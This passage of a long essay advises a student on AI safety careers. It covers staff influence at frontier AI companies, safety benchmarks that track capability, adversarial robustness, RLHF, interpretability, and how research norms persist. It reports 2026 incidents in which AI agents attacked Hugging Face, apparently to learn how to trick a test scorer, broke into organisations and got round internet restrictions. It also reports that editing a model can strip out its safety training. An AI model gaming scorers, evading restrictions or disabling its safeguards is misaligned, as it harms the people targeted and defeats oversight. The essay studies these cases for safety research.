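- keep friends whose income doesn't depend on the company, and spend some working time with an outside safety group
- save enough to be able to quit, and not get used to spending the whole salary
- write to her future self about what she values and which reasons for changing her mind she would accept
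- alternate between companies and independent organisations
- watch for changes in her duties that take her away from the work she came to do.

Meissner calls the suggested precautions very tentative, and there is no evidence on whether any of them works. Writing the letter takes almost no effort, though. She could say in it that she will leave if she is still working on training software after two years, and give a copy to a friend who will remind her.

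A reader of Meissner's list described going through this process. The reader's values became awkward to mention and expensive to act on, though nobody had argued against them. After leaving a charity to train as a nurse practitioner, the reader found that classmates cared more about status and a comfortable income. They seemed threatened by ideas about how little difference one more clinician makes, so the reader avoided the subject. Student debt then made salary a priority in choosing a first job.

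### What staff changed in 2026

Employees can sometimes influence a frontier company's major decisions. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, staff threatened to leave, and he returned and replaced the board. Safety staff had much less success. In spring 2024, several senior people resigned from the team working on controlling highly capable AI, complaining of too little support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. 80,000 Hours says in its repost of *Should you work at a frontier AI company* that events of this period made it more worried about such jobs and led it to revise its advice.

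Employees of several companies tried a different approach in July 2026 with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, so that people could slow it down if they had to. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) makes this request sound stronger than it was.

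The letter shows that many insiders share the student's worries. It is weaker evidence that junior staff can influence their employers, because Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, also signed. Their staff may have persuaded them, or staff may have signed more readily because their leaders approved. The letter also came shortly after a serious security incident at OpenAI, which may have helped it attract signatures and attention.

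Incidents are the best explanation for the pauses in training. In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after another agent got round its internet restrictions.

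Safety staff may still have made a difference, since somebody had to investigate these incidents and argue for stopping. We don't know what less worried employees would have done. Outsiders also played a part, because Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI identified its agents. The pauses were also temporary. By 26 November 2026, OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

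Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is harder to reconcile with strong insider influence. 80,000 Hours had cited the company's original 2023 scaling policy, which tied the development of more powerful models to safeguards, as an example that OpenAI and Google DeepMind seemed to have followed. Anthropic then dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Competition is the most likely cause, and an unusually large group of safety-minded employees didn't prevent the change. Some of them may have agreed with it, since Karnofsky had argued months earlier that a company that stops alone mainly helps its rivals. Carlsmith had been wary of plans that relied on Anthropic making the safe choice at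 great commercial cost.

The effects of the 2026 resignations are hard to assess. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in early September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before he had earned his shares, so the prospect of money doesn't keep everyone from leaving. Within days Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Coxon's departure may have influenced him, but so may the July letter and the summer's break-ins. The departure of seven people from OpenAI in 2021, partly over safety, probably had a larger effect than any of the 2026 resignations. They founded Anthropic, which added another frontier company to the race, the kind of outcome Critch had warned about.

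Even leaders who want to slow down together need outside help. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* (2026) reports a lawsuit that accuses four companies of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offers advice on reducing this legal risk. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. The Center for AI Safety thinks its promises go little further than what companies had already offered, but the signatories also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, and the government's approval might protect those meetings from antitrust claims. If so, the companies needed the approval of a president who had called AI risk a "hoax" before they could safely do some of what their own staff wanted.

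Mowshowitz reported that by late November OpenAI had published figures on how well successive models predict text and had proposed that the industry use this measure to set its pace. This is close to what the July signatories had requested. One of them was OpenAI's chief scientist, who had far more say over the company's research than a newly hired engineer would have.

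## Whether work on present-day problems reduces later risks

If the student accepts the doctorate, she will run her experiments on models that companies will probably have replaced before she graduates. Her thesis can reduce existential risk only if some of its results transfer, meaning that they still help with much more capable systems. The nonprofit's tests for deception have to meet the same standard, because its staff also have only today's models to work on.

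### How results fail to transfer

A method for solving a present-day problem may depend on a design that engineers later abandon. In the 1890s New York had over 100,000 horses, and their dung threatened public health. People found better ways to remove it, but these became useless when cars replaced horses. Collisions remained a danger, but the methods for stopping a runaway horse didn't help engineers design airbags. In AI, too, a problem can disappear with the old design, or survive in a form that the old solutions don't fit. Much present-day safety work assumes that developers finish training a system before they release it. A system that kept learning after release might lose the properties they had checked.

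Companies might also have solved the problem without her, in which case she only brings the solution forward. They have little reason to continue once customers are content, though. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, count reliability in nines:

number of nines = −log10(1 − p)

A system that works with 99% probability has two nines of reliability, and one that works with 99.9% probability has three. A company may stop at three if its customers tolerate one failure in a thousand. Critch calculated that being just 55% sure of avoiding a catastrophe across a million operations requires each one to be about 99.99994% safe, which is more than six nines. A problem can therefore be solved well enough for commercial use and still be dangerous.

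Finally, a result may speed up capabilities more than safety. For example, a new training method might halve a chatbot's rate of harmful answers, from 2% to 1%, but also make it so useful that people ask three times as many questions. If people used to ask 100 million questions, the number of harmful answers would rise from two million to three million.

Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against expecting every project to directly prevent a particular disaster. Accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes, so research can also help by making a safeguard cheaper, or by having one ready when a crisis makes governments want it. They think anomaly detection could become simple and reliable enough for regulators to require. Their argument is fair, but it is also convenient for researchers who have never asked how their work would help.

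### Which safety scores rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score, a weighted average of its results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They chose the weights to capture as much of the variation between the models' results as possible, and the score accounted for 71% of it. They found much the same pattern in 27 base models, which lack the chat models' extra training.

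Then they ranked the models by each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and 0% means no relation. They regarded anything under 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
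|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages (used in scalable oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| AdvGLUE | Copes with typos and reworded sentences | 65.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
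| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated text designed to make it misbehave | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with model capability. On those, a company can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, which is the "safetywashing" of the paper's title. A student who wants counterfactual impact would usually do better to work on other problems, since more capable models will improve these scores without her help.

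The choice of measure can decide the result. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence is accurate differ widely in how they correlate with accuracy itself. The correlation was 95.5% for the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and 20.1% for a measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 95% of the time and always reports 95%. The second measure gives both models a perfect score because their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.0475 for the stronger one, because the stronger model is right more often.

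Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything important. The figures also mix the effect of capability with each company's choices about safety training. The figure for weapons knowledge is negative almost by definition, because a model that knows more biology knows more that is dangerous.

### What newer models add

Studies of later models mostly agree that greater capability doesn't reliably make models safer, but they disagree about whether it makes them more dangerous. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on two knowledge tests were better at completing ordinary retail tasks (a correlation of 60%), but they were also more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −44% with good behaviour).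 The correlation with good behaviour weakened to −16% when the researchers widened the group to 40 models. They ran each model only once and call their analyses exploratory. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models had also disappeared when they tested 18.

Some gains in safety are only gains in competence. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) examines plans that 18 open models wrote for robots. It finds that the share of safe plans is roughly the share that would work multiplied by the share that show an intention to avoid danger. For example, if a larger model raises its share of workable plans from 40% to 80% while the share showing that intention stays at 50%, its share of safe plans rises from 20% to 40%. The actual results were close to this, since the share showing that intention hardly changed with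 model size.

The training that companies choose seems to matter at least as much as model size. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the larger model was more sycophantic than the smaller one in Google's Gemini 2.5 generation, but less sycophantic in generation 3.0. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine models with their successors on the same 40 scenarios. Five successors misbehaved less and four misbehaved more. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability more than would be expected from greater general capability. This favours safety research, provided the people training the models use it.

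### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to see. Researchers hoped that defending image classifiers would teach them to protect more powerful systems, including the scoring models that steer other models' training. They did a great deal of work on the problem. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) used an automated search and found just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples, of which 1,652 might concern defences.

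Most defences failed once researchers attacked them seriously. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the history. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods of detecting attacks. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018, found that seven merely hid the information that attackers use, and got round all seven. Tramèr and colleagues later broke all 13 of the newer defences they tried. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs, has held up better. But it protects only against the kind of attack used in training, and it tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

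Language models made adversarial robustness a harder problem. For an image classifier, researchers could define success exactly, for example as giving the right label despite any change to the image below a certain size. But someone attacking a chatbot can write anything, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. *Position* (2025) argues that adversarial research on language models is making no progress, and warns that another decade of work may achieve little.

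The attacks and the methods of testing transferred to language models better than the defences did. Attackers of image classifiers calculate which small changes would most increase the model's error, and GCG does something similar with text. Researchers also learned to distrust a defence until someone who knows how it works has tried to break it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) credits public leaderboards with making comparisons of defences reliable, but expects fewer outsiders to check defences of language models because the attacks need so much computing power.

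There is some better news about scale. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models the effort needed to keep a risk below a fixed level as

effort = a × N^α

where N is the model's size and a is a constant. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model does. Reanalysing public data on adversarial training for text classifiers, Canale found an α of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much computing power to keep attacks below a 10% success rate. The method's prospects are therefore less bleak than its record on images suggests. This is a single-author preprint about small classifiers, however, and it makes no claim about frontier models. Canale also cites evidence that attackers gain more from extra computing power than defenders do.

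How much of this would have happened anyway depends on the kind of robustness. Ren and colleagues found that performance on naturally difficult photographs correlated at 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, so ordinary progress was solving that problem. Resistance to deliberate attacks on images correlated at −41.8%. Critch's expectation that industry would deal with robustness therefore seems right for naturally difficult images but wrong for deliberate attacks. Resistance to attacks is the better choice for the student, though the work will probably produce a good test more often than a lasting defence.

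### Learning from human feedback

Researchers developed training on human feedback to teach models goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those choices, and then train the first model to earn high scores from the second. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), the technique began with control tasks and moved to language. So the method transferred to systems much more capable than the ones its inventors used.

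People disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback made the world safer. Its defenders can point to models that do more of what their users ask and refuse more of what they shouldn't do. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), though mostly about the method's faults, says it has clear advantages for aligning systems with human goals. In experiments that Canale reviews, models trained with human feedback also became harder to provoke into misbehaving as they got larger, while models trained without it showed no such trend.

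Defenders of near-term work also argue that it could help future AI contribute to alignment research. AI improves fastest at tasks that a computer can mark, such as games, and alignment research isn't one of them. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) includes a risk assessment that expresses the hope that better human feedback would help AI catch up on tasks that a computer can't mark. The assessment also acknowledges that better feedback methods might hasten existential risk by making systems more capable.

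Critch had made the opposing case in 2020. He thought the most likely use of preference learning was to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and show them ads they would click on. He argued that companies would then release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties about them. Hendrycks and Mazeika added that users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them can amount to making it smarter. The correlation of 78.7% for MT-Bench fits this view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, which fits too, although human feedback is only one of those techniques.

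*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the method's scoring model often learns what goes along with people's approval instead of what causes it. If people approve of flattering answers slightly more often, developers may train a model to flatter. Research reviewed by Canale has linked sycophancy to this kind of data.

Nobody has measured what would have happened if safety researchers had not worked on training models with human feedback. Critch thought that the advertising industry would never have neglected the technique. If he was right, safety researchers deserve less blame for the resulting products and less credit for making the models better behaved. Defenders and critics sometimes apply this counterfactual to only the blame or only the credit, but it applies to both. Human feedback probably made ordinary chatbots' answers less harmful. Its effect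 on existential risk depends on how far it brought forward investment in stronger systems, and on whether it still works once people can't judge the answers they are comparing. *Open Problems* warns that relying on the method alone would be risky.

### Interpretability

Critch hoped that interpretability would let developers check their systems and let outsiders hold them to account. In interpretability work that Canale reviews, researchers traced a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests to a single pattern in its internal activity. Others removed about 3% of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and found that the model became much less safe but stayed almost as useful.

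These results are useful because they show how shallow a model's safety training can be, but they also show anyone who can edit a model which parts to remove to disable that training. More generally, research that improves understanding of a system can help people change it for better or worse.

It's harder to say how much interpretability has reduced risk in practice. Ren and colleagues left transparency out of their study because it had no established benchmarks, so we can't say whether progress on it follows capability. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they worked out the agents' motives from the agents' written reasoning, not from patterns inside the network. The written reasoning was very useful, but this method requires models that think in readable language and write down their actual motives, and future models might do neither.

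The student's medical tool marks the part of a scan that a model relied on, but it can't show why an agent chose one plan over another. Her experience of finding that a model has the right answer for the wrong reason would be much more useful for work on long-term risk. Companies have a commercial reason to find out why their products fail, but less reason to pay for tools that would let a regulator or a rival government inspect their models.

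### Fairness

In the safetywashing study, three of the main bias benchmarks had surprisingly low correlations with capability, so larger models were not simply becoming fairer, and reducing bias took deliberate work. Other bias benchmarks tracked capability closely, including a version of the BBQ test whose questions contain enough information to settle the answer. BBQ's developers meant this version as a comparison for the harder one, in which the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for nevertheless reporting the easier version as a measure of safety.

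Fair decisions on loans or medical referrals are worth pursuing for their present benefits alone. The argument that they also reduce existential risk depends on politics, because Critch expected that meeting one public demand would strengthen the next. The evidence so far is discouraging. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing extreme risks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but Silva found that few such frameworks set a threshold for racial disparities. If the demand for fairness had helped produce these frameworks, one might expect them to cover it, so companies seem to have treated fairness and extreme risks as separate demands.

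This is only weak evidence against Critch's mechanism, because a regulator who has learned to audit lending models may be quicker to demand audits of other systems, and the companies' own documents wouldn't record that. Without work on fairness, companies would probably have done less about bias, since many of the people a biased model harms are not customers.

### Critch's forecasts so far

In 2020 Critch scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020 and forecast its score for 2030, with 10 being the most neglected. His forecasts can be compared only roughly with what has happened so far, because 2030 is about four years away and nobody has published a comparable measure for 2026.

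| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 forecast | Signs of attention since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to new conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 | Naturally difficult images improve with ordinary accuracy |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 | Companies use it to train chat assistants |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | With attacks and training for good behaviour, 72% of the safety papers Silva counted |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 | Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 |

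He seems to have predicted the direction of change correctly in all four areas. His boldest forecast was for interpretability, which researchers no longer ignore. The number of ethics papers grew only about as fast as the field as a whole, which fits the small change he predicted for fairness.

Critch's score for preference learning in 2020 is more doubtful. *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) cites a 2022 CSET report that found explosive growth in research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, with reward learning the least developed of the three. Critch had called it the least neglected, but he was counting the advertising industry's work as well as research papers, so both may be right.

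Counting papers can't fully test his claim, because he defined neglect relative to what the world needs. Interpretability could have ten times as many researchers as in 2020 and still be neglected if the systems they study have become a hundred times harder to understand. The student can still conclude that popularity is no longer a reason to choose or avoid interpretability as a whole, and that she should look for questions within it that companies have no reason to pay for.

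### Reward hacking and the Hugging Face incident

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed reward hacking in 2016, and later research predicted the problem well. Canale's review includes experiments in which more capable agents often raised their score while doing worse at the real task. It also includes a theorem that, roughly, if a stand-in for a goal differs from the goal in a way that matters, some possible behaviour can game it, unless the stand-in rewards everything equally.

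In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR and Redwood Research's finding that the agents' most common stated reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Critch warned in 2020 that research on multi-agent systems might make it easier for agents to collude without people.

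Ten years of published work gave researchers a name for this behaviour and good reason to expect it, but didn't prevent it at OpenAI, one of the best-resourced companies in the world. There are at least three possible explanations: researchers had no adequate remedy, OpenAI didn't use the remedies they had, or it used them and they failed. The best advice for the student depends on which is true. If there was no adequate remedy, she should look for one, but if OpenAI left a good one unused, a colleague inside the company would have helped more than another paper.

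The investigation couldn't settle this because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well the company's safeguards worked. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Earlier research may already have made such incidents rarer or less severe. OpenAI paused some training after the attack, which shows that it took the problem seriously, but not that it knew how to fix it.

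### Questions to ask about a project

The student can put these questions to the professor about a thesis, and to the nonprofit about its tests.

1. Which failure of a much more capable system could this prevent or reveal? An indirect answer is good enough, such as making a safeguard cheaper, if she can say who would then use it.
2. What does the method assume about the system? It may need the system to reason in readable words, stop learning before release, or be unable to recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so that assumption is already failing.
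3. Does the problem shrink as models improve? She should try the measure on models of several sizes from several companies, and distrust any pattern that rests on seven of them.
4. Who would pay for a solution anyway, and how reliable would it have to be to satisfy them?
5. How much does the method improve ordinary abilities? Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both the gain in safety and the effect on general capability. If both rise, she should compare the method with simply using a better model.
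6. Has anyone who understands the method tried hard to break it? If she has only tested it against attacks she invented herself, she doesn't yet know whether it works.
7. Does the score distinguish a small failure from a disaster? *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 79% reduce safety to passing or failing.
8. Who has to adopt the result, and what would it cost them? A company may accept a better test readily and refuse a safeguard that slows its product.
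9. What would show within a year that the result won't transfer? If she finds that a chatbot stops admitting to being a machine when a user seems distressed, she can repeat the experiment on the next model released. If the fault has gone and nobody tried to fix it, she should choose another topic.

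## How long a research field's values last and who can change them

The student could reduce long-term risk by changing what her colleagues count as good work, even if none of her results transfer to stronger systems. Suppose she persuades the 500 people in her subfield not to trust a defence until someone who knows how it works has tried to break it. This habit will improve research on systems that nobody has designed yet if they keep it for thirty years, but most of her effort will be wasted if they drop it after three.

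People who hope to influence a field's values have a reason to enter it early, while its habits are still forming. A field whose values last would preserve a newcomer's reform, but it also preserves the values she wants to replace.

### What keeps values in place

A doctoral student learns what a good research question is mostly from one supervisor, whose approval she needs to graduate. The people who later decide whether to hire her succeeded by the existing standards and tend to look for the same successes, especially papers at a few leading conferences. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) points out that authors write those papers to win over reviewers from the same community.

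Benchmarks may be the hardest of these influences to change. Researchers reuse the same datasets for years or decades because it is hard to compare a new method with old ones on a new test. Some reviewers expect a paper's method to beat every earlier system. So a student who thinks a benchmark measures the wrong thing still has to do well on it, and her result becomes another score for the next student to beat.

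Funding panels and prize committees also consist largely of people the field has already rewarded. The field's technology affects its values too. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that types of model, such as deep learning or the older support vector machines, guide and organise research. If so, a switch to a new type of model might disrupt a field's standards faster than any argument about ethics.

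A single department can't easily depart from the field's values. If it rewarded its students for careful work that failed instead of for record scores, other departments might not hire those students, and good applicants who noticed this might go elsewhere.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration. Let v be the average weight, out of 100, that a field's members give to safety when they judge a paper, and r the weight that recruits would give it when they arrive. Each year a share d of the field is new. Recruits adopt the field's values with weight λ and keep their own with weight 1 − λ, so next year's average is

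v(next year) = (1 − d) × v + d × [λ × v + (1 − λ) × r]

Subtracting r from both sides shows that the gap between the field's values and those recruits bring shrinks every year by the factor

1 − d(1 − λ)

| New members each year (d) | Weight on existing values (λ) | Yearly factor | Half-life of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.98 | 34 years |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.92 | 8 years |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.94 | 11 years |
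| 30% | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.5 years |

Suppose reformers have raised the average weight on safety to 30, while recruits keep arriving with a weight of 10. With 10% new members a year and strong training, the average takes 34 years to fall to 20, which is a loss of half the gain. If the field grows so fast that 30% of its members are new each year, the same fall takes only 11 years with the same training.

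*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the NeurIPS conference accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and over 4,500 in 2024, which is about 11% growth a year. If the number of researchers grew at that rate and nobody left, about 10% of them would be new each year. If a tenth also left every year, 19% would be new, and with λ = 0.8 the half-life would be 18 years. However, the number of papers is only a rough proxy for the number of researchers.

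Hendrycks's plan to draw thousands of researchers into safety would raise d further. That would weaken the mainstream habits he dislikes, but it would also dilute the small original group's shared concern about extinction, unless the newcomers learned it from them.

The model gives a less obvious answer about what one newcomer can do. Suppose the student gives safety a weight D points higher than other recruits do, and the field has N members. After she has absorbed the field's values, she keeps (1 − λ)D of that difference, so she moves the average by (1 − λ)D/N. Her effect then fades at the same rate as any other gap. If the field stays the same size, adding up her effect over all later years gives

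[(1 − λ)D/N] ÷ [d(1 − λ)] = D/(dN)

A researcher who joins a field that holds its values firmly changes them less, but the change lasts proportionally longer, so λ cancels out. By this calculation, entering early helps because the field is small, and how long its values last doesn't affect her total influence.

With d = 0.1, her total effect is 10D/N whatever λ is, but λ affects when it comes. In the first ten years, 5.7D/N arrives in a field with λ = 0.2, compared with 1.8D/N in a field with λ = 0.8. Someone who cares mainly about the next decade should therefore look for a field whose values are easy to change.

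Nobody has measured λ for machine learning, and the model leaves out a lot. In the model, a famous professor and a first-year student have equal influence, and researchers never change their minds after joining the field.

### What the papers reward

Birhane and colleagues studied the values in machine learning research by examining the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and marked every sentence that presented a quality as desirable.

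The researchers began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, and added other values as they found them in the papers. They marked more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values. Two people independently marked 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of their judgements about sentences. On a stricter measure, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.45 on the values in each paper. They agreed much better on which values were most common.

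| What the paper does | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Values performance | 96% |
| Values generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Values building on past work | 88% |
| Values quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Values efficiency | 84% |
| Values novelty | 77% |
| Mentions a need of society | 32% |
| Rigorously connects the work to such a need | 4% |
| Mentions a possible negative effect | 2% |

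None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Even papers on identifying people in images or swapping faces in videos left out the well-known ways to misuse those techniques.

The researchers also argue that the field defines its most prized values in ways that concentrate power. Their best example is efficiency, which 84% of papers valued. Only 15% of those papers valued using few resources, and many presented efficiency as a way to train on more data or build larger models. The counts support this reading but don't prove it, since a method that uses fewer resources can help a small laboratory even if its inventors never say so.

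Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because they are better evidence of what the field rewards than typical papers are. They are weaker evidence of what authors privately care about. Conference papers are short, and a researcher who works on medical images may not mention the value of treating disease because her colleagues already accept it. But if a possible harm doesn't affect whether a paper is accepted, she has little reason to spend half a page on it.

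This is partly good news for the student, because robustness is a kind of generalisation, so reviewers already have a reason to like a thesis on it. But she would find it harder to publish a paper whose main result was that a popular defence is dangerous to rely on. Birhane and colleagues found that papers seldom openly criticised other papers' datasets, methods or goals.

There seems to be no strict replication. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), Jiang, August and colleagues extended the idea to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values and used word lists to find the same values in the rest. In computer vision and other AI subfields, the abstracts again stressed performance, generalisation and novelty.

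Seven of the ten values also became more common in AI abstracts over the decade. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that researchers now state their values more clearly, but it could also mean that the field came to care about more things. Word lists are poorly suited to telling these explanations apart. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling and found that it favoured values that are easy to spot. Neither study shows that reviewers began to reward different work.

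### What happens when a leader dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die and a generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used keywords to find the subfields around each researcher's recent papers, and compared these with similar subfields whose eminent researchers had lived.

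After a star died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the increase had made up for the decline. The outsiders' extra papers were also unusually good, judging by citations. The number of their papers in the most cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number of their least cited papers fell slightly, though that fall may be due to chance.

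Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield before. They kept to its main topics but drew on newer work and ideas from outside it, without overturning what researchers in the field already believed.

It seems more likely that outsiders were reluctant to compete with someone so accomplished than that stars used their power to keep rivals out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge grants for the American government's main medical research funder, and only three others edited journals. The increase was about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars and 4% after the others. Outsiders also seemed to enter less when the star's collaborators held influential positions or the subfield was close-knit, although many of these differences could be due to chance.

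Azoulay told the American Economic Association, "The blocked contributors of today will be those doing the blocking tomorrow." If the student became the leading figure in robustness, she might discourage the next person with a better idea.

The study counts papers and doesn't measure values, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it to fields organised differently. Machine learning grows faster than most of biology, and a few companies can outspend everyone else in it. Still, the results suggest that a school of thought built around one professor may shrink after that professor dies, and that a newcomer can change a subfield more easily if nobody dominates it. They give little support to Planck's view that old scientists never change their minds. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found hardly any evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more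 slowly than novices.

### The NeurIPS experiment with impact statements

Conference organisers can try to change values directly. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Since 98 of the 100 papers in Birhane's sample did not mention harm, this was a large change to what authors had to write.

The separate statement was short-lived. By 2021 the conference had moved the subject into a checklist. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), which describes an experiment on the conference's own reviewing, reproduces the checklist in an appendix. One question is whether the authors discussed any potential negative societal impacts, and others cover limitations, assumptions and ethics guidelines. The paper's answer on societal impacts is yes, with a reference to a short section.

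So the rule lasted in a weaker form. Authors now have to consider the question, but they can do so in a minute, and Birhane and colleagues record that some researchers dismissed impact statements as a "bureaucratic constraint". Nobody seems to have repeated their count on later papers, so it is unclear how much more authors now write about harm. It is even less clear whether a thoughtful answer improves a paper's chances of acceptance. If it doesn't, researchers are still rewarded for the same things as before, even though the requirement has changed what they write.

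Reproducibility is a more encouraging comparison. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) describes a move towards open, repeatable work at five conferences. It used a language model to sort papers by several questions about reproducibility and to quote the passage supporting each answer. A reviewer can check most of these points quickly, such as whether a paper provides its code. Judging the quality of a discussion of possible harm takes much longer, and reviewers may disagree. The student's imagined rule about defences would be closer to reproducibility, because a reviewer can see whether anyone who knew how a defence worked had tried to break it.

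### What researchers now believe about the risk

Surveys give the best evidence that opinion inside the field can move fast. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in the first three surveys were identical. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the third had 2,778 respondents.

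AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of researchers in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results. The survey asked how likely advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was about 18%. Across three wordings of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

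Their forecasts also changed. In the 2016 survey, the combined answers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The even-odds date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

This is too fast for the simple model. If 30% of the field was new in 2023 and everyone else still expected 2059, the newcomers would have had to expect 2019, four years before they answered, to bring the average down to 2047. Combined forecasts don't average exactly this way, but many existing researchers must have changed their minds, or a very different group must have replied. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it probably persuaded more people than a new generation of students could have.

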